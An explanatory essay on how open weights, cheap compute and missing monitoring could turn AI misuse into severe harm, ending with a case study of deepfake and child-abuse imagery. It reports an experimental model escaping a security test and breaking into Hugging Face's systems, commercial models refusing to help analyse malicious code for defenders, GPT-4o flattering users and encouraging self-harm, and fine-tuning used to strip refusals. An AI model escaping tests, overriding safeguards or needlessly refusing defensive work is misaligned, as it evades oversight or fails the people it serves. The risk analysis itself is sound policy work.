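# Path dependence in AI risk: how open weights, cheap compute and missing monitoring could turn minor harms into severe ones

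## Open weights, fine-tuning, compute and monitoring

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change. Most well-known chatbots instead run on hosted models, which the provider keeps on its own computers and users reach over the internet. The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse and cut off users, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do for downloaded copies.

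In a path-dependent process, early events or choices shape later outcomes and are hard or impossible to undo. Releasing a model's weights is one such choice, because nobody can take back a published model. Whether AI misuse that is now mostly a nuisance becomes severe may depend on earlier choices about who gets powerful models, how cheap the computing power to run them is, and whether anyone monitors how people use them.

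### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes information through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The weights hold everything the model learns, so anyone who has them needs only hardware and some software to run the model.

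Developers train a general-purpose model in stages, starting with billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model. A base language model holds a great deal of information, but it has only been trained to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of similar questions.

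Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Developers use it to turn the base model into an assistant, by showing it instructions paired with good answers or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a poison. These refusals are one kind of safeguard, or measure that limits misuse. Others include filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. A filter is a separate program, but a trained refusal is stored in the weights with everything else the model learned, so more training can alter it.

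A base model never went through that stage, so it has no trained refusals to remove, but it may still refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that, in its tests, base models from 2024 or earlier refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the versions trained to chat. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests.

Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall (2026) reports in *America's AI giants want safety controls. China's open models complicate that* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

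### What ends when someone downloads the weights

Users reach a hosted model only through its provider, which can log requests and responses, block some of them, close accounts, update the model for everyone at once, and withdraw it. Monitoring means detecting and stopping misuse by watching how people use models or computing power. For a hosted model, it depends on the provider's logs.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer loses most of these powers once the weights are public. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The developer also cannot check who its users are or enforce its rules on them. Hosting companies commonly run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, an arrangement that falls between the two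 extremes.

| Power | Hosted model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Downloaded copy on a user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log use | Developer can | Host can; developer sees nothing | Nobody but the user |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer can | Host can, if it chooses to | User can switch filters off |
| Ban a user | Developer can | Host can, but the user can go to another host | Nobody can |
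| Update the model | At once, for everyone | Only if the host adopts the update | Only if the user adopts it |
| Withdraw the model | Developer can | Host can stop offering it | Nobody can; the copy keeps working |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

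Some obstacles remain after release. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Licences are a weaker obstacle. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

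Much actual use falls in the middle column of the table. Hall reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Developers can also host their own open models, so Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that published the weights of Kimi K3, can still sell access to its models. A host that keeps logs can spot a customer who is generating scam messages and close the account, much as OpenAI could. But it can monitor only its own customers. Someone worried about being caught can pick a host that keeps no logs, or rent a machine and run the weights there.

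Safeguards on hosted models also have gaps. Some providers let customers fine-tune their hosted models, and customers have used this to override the models' refusals. Providers also know little about how people use the answers. A log may show that somebody asked for a persuasive letter written as if from a bank, but not whether the letter was used in a training course for bank staff or sent to a thousand pensioners.

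Developers who publish a model's weights give up control over it, but researchers can then study the model directly, hospitals and law firms can use it without sending confidential data to anyone, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Many call such models "open source", but they usually don't meet the standard definition, which requires an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. Withholding this information does little to prevent misuse, because the weights are all that a misuser needs.

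### Removing refusals and adding ability

Malicious fine-tuning is meant to make a model willing to help with harm, better at it, or both. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, treats willingness and ability separately. The two take very different amounts of resources to change.

Removing a model's refusals takes little data and little computing. A model trained on a large share of the published chemistry literature can already answer many chemistry questions, and refusal training only changes how it responds to some of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. This is a notable concession because three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, an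 open-weight model with advanced hacking ability. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident. Researchers are working on refusals that resist further training, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can only make this burdensome.

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more skilled. A model that was poor at finding flaws in software will now help a hacker look for them, but it will still be poor at it. The resulting harm therefore depends on what the model could already do, and models' capabilities are changing. Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They point to evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so removing the safeguards,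 which is inexpensive, unlocks more in a strong model than in a weak one.

Adding knowledge or skill is harder because someone has to collect specialised material, much of which only an expert could assemble or check, and then train the model on it at length, often with practice tasks and tools such as a web browser. The attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined has technical expertise, good training software, the means to gather specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. Most criminals lack these resources. Even so, that budget is far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, so an attacker who can't afford to build one needs an open-weight model. Training a model for harmless purposes, such as general biology or network defence, may also make it more useful to an attacker.

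These costs fall on whoever modifies a model first, so they limit who can make a modification much more than who ends up using it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. Once one of the more capable groups has altered a model and published the result, an ordinary user can download and run it. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, which are versions without refusals.

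### Compute and the models of late 2026

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model, and people usually rent it by the hour. Building a leading model takes an enormous amount, fine-tuning one takes much less, and answering a single question takes very little. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models still takes substantial compute and expertise.

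That protection weakens with time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Compute also affects how well a given model performs. Many recent models do better on hard problems in mathematics and science when they have more processing time, so a user with a large budget can get more out of the same weights than a user with a laptop.

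A company that rents out compute also keeps records of its customers and their payments, even when the model's developer does not know who is using the model. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware leaves no such record.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. In October, it estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, make most of the leading open-weight models, though OpenAI and Meta have also released some.

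### From annoyance to severe harm

The severity of a misuse depends largely on how hard its effects are to absorb and whether anyone can reverse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines societal resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

An annoyance is easy to deal with and reversible. Filters catch most spam, for example, and recipients delete the rest. A severe harm is a death, a lasting injury, or damage on a regional or national scale, such as a power cut across a province that lasts for weeks. Most of the misuse that people worry about today falls between the two.

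Fraud can be little more than an annoyance, as when a bank refunds a stolen payment and the victim loses only an afternoon. It is much worse for a pensioner who loses their life savings and may never recover the money.

Sexual abuse imagery is more severe than most fraud. The person pictured cannot get the image back because copies keep circulating, and the psychological injury can last for years. For that victim the harm can be severe in the full sense, although no single image disrupts a region. Wholly synthetic images that depict no real child are somewhat different, but they can still hurt children indirectly, for instance when investigators spend time searching for a victim who does not exist.

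Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is the hardest to rate by severity because the harm depends so much on the target. A small firm with offline backups can restore its systems without paying, after a short disruption. If a hospital loses its records while treating patients, some of those patients may die. Much the same software could cause regional damage if used to attack a fuel or electricity network.

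Small harms can also add up to a severe one. If a thief takes $500 from each of two million people, most of those households will recover, but the total loss is $1 billion. Defences built for occasional cases may fail when there are many. A bank that refunds a few hundred victims a month may stop when there are a hundred thousand, so losses that were once reversible no longer are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar build-up across model releases. Each release may add little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do without it, but a series of them can still raise the total risk substantially.

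## The argument that early choices decide how severe the harm becomes

Most misuse of AI today does limited damage, partly because misusers face obstacles. A scammer may be unable to get a capable model, pay to run it at scale, or avoid notice for long. Some researchers fear that these obstacles will weaken just as models become more capable, and that nobody will be able to restore them. Their argument has four premises:

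1. Limits on access, cost and detection keep most present misuse small.
2. Open weights, cheap compute and missing monitoring each relax one of these limits.
3. Models' abilities keep rising, so a successful misuse could do more damage.
4. Some of the choices that relax the limits are irreversible.

Therefore the same technology can lead to mild or severe harm, depending on what developers and governments choose and when they choose it.

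The premise that some choices are irreversible makes timing matter much more, because a government may have to act before it knows how serious the harm will be. If every choice could be reversed, the government could wait for serious harm, then restrict access or require monitoring, and the harm would fall again.

A lack of motive, skill or materials can prevent harm even when access, cost and detection don't. Most people don't want to hurt anyone, and someone who learns from a model how a poison works still has to obtain it. Removing one limit makes little difference while another still stops the attacker.

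Hosting a model may also restrict access less than the argument assumes. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that its investigators had prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites this finding alongside interviews with former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. The investigators did not need open weights to get their plans, although a plan is still far from an attack, and a company that hosts a chatbot can at least log such requests.

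### Path dependence in economics

The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur did much to develop the idea of path dependence. Its best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David discussed in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the typewriters of the 1870s. As touch typing spread, typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this feedback kept QWERTY dominant even after a better layout, Dvorak, appeared in the 1930s, a situation economists call lock-in.

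Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind a well-known 1989 article, models people choosing between technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that a railway gains more from a gauge, the distance between the rails, when more of the railways it connects to use the same one. In Arthur's model, small chance events, such as who chooses first, do not always average out and can decide which technology takes the market.

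A simple game with an urn shows how early choices can shape later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each colour stands for a technology, and each draw for a new customer who tends to copy earlier ones.

| Draws so far | Red balls | Blue balls | Chance that the next ball is red |
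|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Red | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Red, red | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Red, red, red | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Blue, blue | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Red, blue | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Blue, red | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The first draw moves the chance of drawing red from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red ball raises that chance only from 50% to 50.5%. The share of red balls therefore settles, but at a level that differs from game to game and depends heavily on the first few draws. With a fair coin, by contrast, an early run of heads has almost no effect on the share of heads after ten thousand flips.

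*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews a series of articles in which two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, attacked David's account. They disputed the evidence that Dvorak was faster and argued that many supposed cases of path dependence are harmless or correctable. A country loses nothing, for example, by driving on the left because earlier generations did. Other choices may look bad in hindsight even though nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis considered path dependence an economic failure only when people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not. They thought such failures were rare, because anyone who spots one can usually profit by fixing it.

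The cost of switching helps explain which mistakes persist. Suppose retraining a typist costs $500. If a faster layout would save $800 of the typist's time, an employer has good reason to switch. If it would save only $300, it makes sense to stay with QWERTY, even if everyone would have been better off starting with the other layout. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* adds that keeping the old technology can be each person's best choice, given what everyone else is doing, while leaving the group worse off than it could be.

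In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (David, 1997), David called the critics' classification at best of limited use for studying history and potentially misleading for policy. He also pointed out that path-dependent processes differ in how predictable they are and in whether they produce lock-in. Showing that history influenced an outcome therefore does not show that people are stuck with it or that it is bad.

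The critics' distinctions apply to AI models too. Publishing a weak translation model is irreversible but probably harmless. A developer might publish a model that passes every available test, and somebody might find a dangerous use for it two years later. Or the developer might find the danger in testing and publish anyway. Only the last case is clearly an avoidable mistake.

Much therefore depends on how well developers can detect danger before a release. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) quotes a warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang proposes that developers state before testing what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation,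 infrastructure, money and time. A test designed around an amateur working for a weekend may miss what a funded group could do in a year.

Tests this uncertain are a reason to delay an irreversible choice, because a developer that holds back a model can still publish it later. But delay can also do harm. Hugging Face would have been worse off without a capable open-weight model when it investigated the break-in of summer 2026.

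### Which choices people can reverse

Publishing weights is the clearest irreversible choice. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, wrote that a release has no "undo" function if it turns out to cause significant harm. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version, people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason not to install it. Princeton Engineering (2024) reports that Microsoft quickly fixed a hosted image model after people used it to make nude images of Taylor Swift, but that such a fix is impossible for open models.

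Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse than adopting QWERTY. An employer can pay typists enough to learn a new layout, but a criminal with a useful model has no wish to replace it with a safer one, and no government could be sure that every copy was gone, however much it paid. Unlike QWERTY, a release needs no feedback among users to become permanent, because one person with a copy is enough to keep the model available.

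Even some opponents of restriction accept that releases can be permanent. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that a model may be impossible to withdraw if people discover its dangerous abilities only after release. But it rejects paywalls and firewalls as the main protection against catastrophe, and argues that many different actors should help manage risk. The disagreement is mostly about whether other defences can make up for the loss of control.

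A permanent copy of a model can become less dangerous over time. An old model that is good at finding flaws in 2026 software becomes less useful to a hacker as companies fix those flaws, although many organisations run outdated software for years. Biology is different, because nobody can update the human body in the same way. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that by 2035 users will easily get round the refusals of today's leading models, while some of the models' abilities will be just as deadly. A company could shut down an old hosted model, so the argument mainly concerns the open-weight equivalents that Mcmurchie expects to follow. Mcmurchie admits that the post's examples of possible damage, such as an attack on a nation's air traffic control, are guesses. Even if they are wrong, safety improvements do not reach models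 that are already in circulation.

Because publication cannot be undone, one developer's decision also matters a great deal. If nine companies keep a dangerous ability private and a tenth publishes it, the ability is public. If, hypothetically, ten companies decided independently and each had a 10% chance of publishing within a year, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 65%. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. They propose tiers of access, in which a developer may release a model more openly after assessing its risks and demonstrating its safety.

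Monitoring is much easier to change. A company that keeps no logs can start keeping them, and a government can require it to. But the company cannot recover logs it never kept, so investigators may never learn who misused its service before then. Providers can add monitoring only to models they still host, so each release of weights may shrink the share of use that monitoring can cover.

Compute prices can also rise as well as fall. Shortages can raise them, and governments can tax or restrict chip sales. Chips that people already own keep working, but their owners have to pay for electricity, and the chips eventually wear out. A shortage does not erase a model that somebody has already modified and posted online.

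Harm that depends on present conditions differs from harm that depends on the order of past choices, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a hosting company stops checking for scams and fraud rises. If it resumes its checks, fraud through its service should fall back to roughly the old level. The victims may never recover their money, but the amount of new fraud depends on the checks in place at the time.

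Order matters when a developer plans to test a model for dangerous abilities and to publish its weights. If it tests first and finds a danger, it can keep the weights private. If it publishes first and finds the same danger a month later, other people already have copies. In the urn, by contrast, the number of past draws of each colour matters but their order does not, because a red draw followed by a blue one leaves the same balls as a blue draw followed by a red one.

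The order of events can also affect how much harm defences prevent. Hospitals that improve their security before a capable hacking model becomes public may avoid most of the damage. If they make the same improvements a year later, they may end up equally secure, but patients could have died in the meantime. Seger and colleagues allow for this when they recommend that developers withhold some highly capable models "at least initially". They expect some of these models may become safe to release later, as society becomes more resilient and safety methods improve.

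### A simple model of harm

A short formula shows how the three conditions interact:

Harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success × share not stopped

The success rate is the share of attempts that would work if nobody intervened. The share not stopped accounts for intervention by anyone, including AI providers, banks and the police. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 2% of which would succeed without any defence, and each success does $10,000 of damage. That would be 20 successes and $200,000 of damage. If defenders stop 90% of those 20, two succeed and the damage falls to $20,000.

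| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Share not stopped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All limits in place | 1,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Weak monitoring | 1,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 80% | $160,000 |
| Weak monitoring and five times the attempts | 5,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 80% | $800,000 |
| The same, with twice the success rate | 5,000 | 4% | $10,000 | 80% | $1.6 million |
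| All limits in place, but far more damage per success | 1,000 | 2% | $10 million | 10% | $20 million |

If defenders stop only 20% of attempts instead of 90%, harm rises eightfold, from $20,000 to $160,000. If monitoring stays strong but there are five times as many attempts, harm rises to $100,000. Separately, these changes add $140,000 and $80,000, a total of $220,000, but they add $780,000 when they happen together because each extra attempt is also much more likely to succeed.

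Multiplication also means that small changes in a good defence have a large effect on total harm. If the share that defenders stop falls from 99% to 98%, harm doubles, although the defence still looks almost perfect. A fall from 20% to 19% increases harm by only about 1%.

Each of the three conditions can affect more than one term. Cheap compute allows more attempts and may also raise the success rate by giving models more processing time. Missing monitoring raises the share not stopped and may encourage attempts by people who would otherwise fear being caught. Open weights can affect every term: they give access to people whom hosted models would have refused, allow skilled users to fine-tune a model for a particular crime, and move some attempts to where no provider can see them.

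A variation on the example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose monitoring is weak and harm is $160,000. If all 1,000 attempts go through hosted models, restoring strong monitoring reduces harm to $20,000. But suppose developers have since published the weights of comparable models, and half the attempts have moved to private hardware, where nobody stops them. Strong monitoring still stops 90% of hosted attempts, but that is now only 45% of the total. Restoring it therefore reduces harm only to $110,000.

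In the case with $800,000 of harm, there are 80 successes instead of two, but each still costs $10,000. Damage per success can rise only if the attacker becomes able to do more or picks a more vulnerable target. A better model might let an attacker shut down a whole company instead of one computer, or the attacker might choose a hospital instead of a shop. Fine-tuning and extra compute can also increase the damage per success, but only by making the model more capable.

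In the last row of the table, each success causes $10 million of damage, so two successes cause $20 million even with all the limits in place. That is far more than the worst case at $10,000 per success. Rising ability could therefore make misuse severe even without open weights, cheap compute or any lapse in monitoring. If those conditions were also present, 80 successes would cause $800 million of damage.

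In reality, the terms also affect one another. Newcomers may be less skilled than the people already making attempts. If the 4,000 extra attempts succeeded only 0.5% of the time, the harm with weak monitoring would be $320,000, not $800,000. Better detection could also deter attempts, and defenders may watch more closely for an attack on a power station than for a fake invoice. Averages can also hide rare disasters, because a thousand small frauds and one fatal attack could have the same average damage as a thousand medium-sized frauds. To find the marginal risk of a real release, someone would have to estimate the terms with and without it.

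### Versions of the argument since 2023

Seger and colleagues set out much of this argument when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading hosted models and Meta had just published Llama 2. They thought open release had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that models had arguably not yet reached the level needed for the most extreme risks. They were concerned about models "likely to emerge in the near future". They expected fine-tuning to require less expertise and compute over time, which would spread dangerous abilities to more people.

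Seger and colleagues also questioned whether openness would help defenders as much with AI models as it does with ordinary software. Programmers who find a flaw in an open-source program can usually write and distribute a fix. A flaw in an AI model is often harder to understand and repair, and developers who have built products on the model may never adopt the repair. Seger and colleagues suggested staged releases and special access for researchers and auditors to keep some of the benefits of openness at lower risk.

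Stephen Casper and colleagues published a more recent version, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, on 15 October 2026 through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what could have caused it. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical terror attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

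Casper explained the study in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* In the study, a major event is a terrorism incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. In the simple model above, it would take more than 100,000 successes at $10,000 each to exceed $1 billion, and they would hardly count as one incident. A major event therefore requires much greater damage per success.

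Casper predicts that such an event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. The prediction would be wrong if terrorists used a well-protected hosted model. But unless people agree beforehand on what counts as well protected, they could call any hosted model that helped an attacker poorly safeguarded. Casper also does not say which is more likely, so we might learn little from a confirming attack about whether open weights are the greater danger.

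According to Pazzanese, the study concludes that the outcome will depend largely on choices companies and governments are making now. Casper hopes the work will be useful even if it fails to prevent a first attack, by speeding up an informed discussion that could prevent a second or third. Critics of early restriction expect correction to come sooner, arguing that smaller harms would prompt it before a disaster happened.

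Other researchers expect a more gradual change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), the Washington think tank CSIS predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses. In the model, that would mostly mean more attempts at things extremists already do. This could still lead to deaths if it brought in more recruits, but it would not by itself make each attack more destructive.

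## Image generators and the spread of sexual abuse imagery

Image generators met all three conditions early. From August 2022, anyone could download the weights of a capable image generator, fine-tune it on a home computer and use it without anyone keeping a log. People soon used such models to make sexual images of real women without their consent, and of children. Researchers have counted many of the models and some of the images that reached the internet, but nobody can count the images that stay on private computers.

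Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that skilled users were making fake sexual images with Photoshop long before these models existed, and that AI tools for the purpose spread from 2017. These methods took skill or time, or gave unconvincing results. In April 2022 OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, which could turn a short description into a nearly photographic image. OpenAI ran it as a hosted model, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked requests for explicit content or celebrities, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got past some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

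### From one release to thousands of variants

Four months after the release of DALL-E 2, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0. It added a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content, but none was a real barrier to misuse. Stability AI had trained the model on LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images and captions that included a substantial amount of pornography.

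At first, people mostly used the model to make sexual images of celebrities. Within months, other programmers had published tools for adapting it to depict a chosen person, which put anyone with photographs online at risk. Some built websites and apps that made the images for customers with no technical skill. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the research company Graphika of 34 providers of such images, which together had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. These providers could keep logs and ban users, as OpenAI did, but their business depended on the misuse.

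In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted the fine-tuned variants that people shared openly. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, an image-model sharing site that opened in November 2022. These models almost always produced deepfakes, which are realistic likenesses of real people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The researchers also manually reviewed 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight image generator. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent. One person labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

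These are counts of models, and not every deepfake is sexual. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude". But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its site. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what each model would produce. One download might lead to no images or to thousands, and the count leaves out models that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

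A small group did most of the fine-tuning. 2,804 people had uploaded a celebrity model, and one of them had uploaded 975. On average, each uploader's models were downloaded more than 5,000 times, so for every person who modified a model, a great many could use the result. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips on the site totaled roughly $1,500.

### Counting child sexual abuse imagery

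The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on AI-generated imagery of child sexual abuse. The foundation is a British charity that searches for such material and works to remove it. Its analysts first saw AI-generated examples in early 2023. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that they had identified more than 20,000 suspected images by the end of that year. The table shows how many images and videos they have since confirmed as realistic and criminal.

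| Type of material | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not in this count |

The 2024 figure for still images is inferred from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which reports that the combined total grew 14% in 2025. If that is right, still images fell that year while videos surged. The newest figure, from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), already exceeds the total for all of 2025.

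Such swings probably reflect where analysts looked as well as how much offenders made. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or embedded data shows that it is, so they may file the most realistic fakes as photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated images made up 1% of the abuse images the foundation acted on in 2025. Among the AI videos, 65% fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

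Other counts are larger but less precise. Kamachee and colleagues report that the main American hotline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though these also cover other kinds of exploitation, such as written guides to grooming children. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries disclosed that somebody had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year.

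Some of this material harms existing victims of abuse. The foundation's analysts have found free models that offenders trained on pictures of Olivia, the analysts' name for a girl whose abuse ended when she was eight. She is now in her twenties, and anyone with a copy of one of these models can keep making new images of her. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 such add-on models on one dark-web forum, some of which generate likenesses of identified victims.

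### What each condition contributed

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion came out in the same year with broadly similar abilities, but only Stable Diffusion, which had open weights, became a common tool for sexual deepfakes. But the models also differed in their training data, since OpenAI had filtered out sexual images and Stability AI had not.

Stability AI's own later releases help separate these causes. In November 2022 it published Stable Diffusion 2.0, also with open weights, after filtering adult content out of the training data. In July 2023 it published SDXL, which it appears to have trained on sexual images again. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 variants of the original 1.x models tagged for sexual content on Civitai, compared with 186 for the 2.x models and 19,015 for SDXL. A model's popularity for this purpose therefore depended on what it had learned before release, not only on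 whether its weights were open.

The filtered model may not have reduced total misuse, though. The study's ratios imply that the number of variants without a sexual tag also fell, from roughly 76,000 for 1.x to about 900 for 2.x. Most people who built on Stable Diffusion ignored the new version, which they could do because they still had the old one.

The need for computing power was a weak barrier from early on and became weaker. Fine-tuning an image model needs only a consumer-grade computer, and Hawkins and colleagues found that four-fifths of the celebrity models were small add-on files, which take little computing power to make and are easy to share. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux made better pictures and also took little computing power to adapt, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from lower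 computing needs.

Some of the evidence on monitoring comes from offenders, who evidently believe it works well enough to be worth avoiding. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen dark-web forums advise members against using hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try. The foundation calls open models these offenders' "tool of choice".

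Civitai also let people generate images on its own website, where its computing supplier, OctoML, could see what they asked for. 404 Media found that OctoML executives had said some of the output could count as child pornography. The companies then introduced new measures against abuse.

### Grok: mass harm from a hosted model

On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter real photographs, Newswav reports. Two days later Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the chatbot with requests to undress women and children. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

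Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million. Its count included images of men and children, and it classed anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated that there were more than 23,000 in all.

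For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. It is unclear whether Grok's output exceeded what people made with open models, since researchers can't see most of that material. They could measure the Grok episode so precisely only because the images were public.

Open weights are therefore not necessary for mass harm. People did not have to download or fine-tune Grok, which was part of a network that millions already used. xAI could monitor the misuse, because the requests went through its own systems and the results appeared on its own site, but it did not act on what it could see. The safety of hosted models depends on the provider's willingness to set limits, which can change from one month to the next. In November 2025, weeks before the surge began, Kamachee and colleagues had found that Grok's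 video generator was less overrepresented in sexual forums than the leading open models were.

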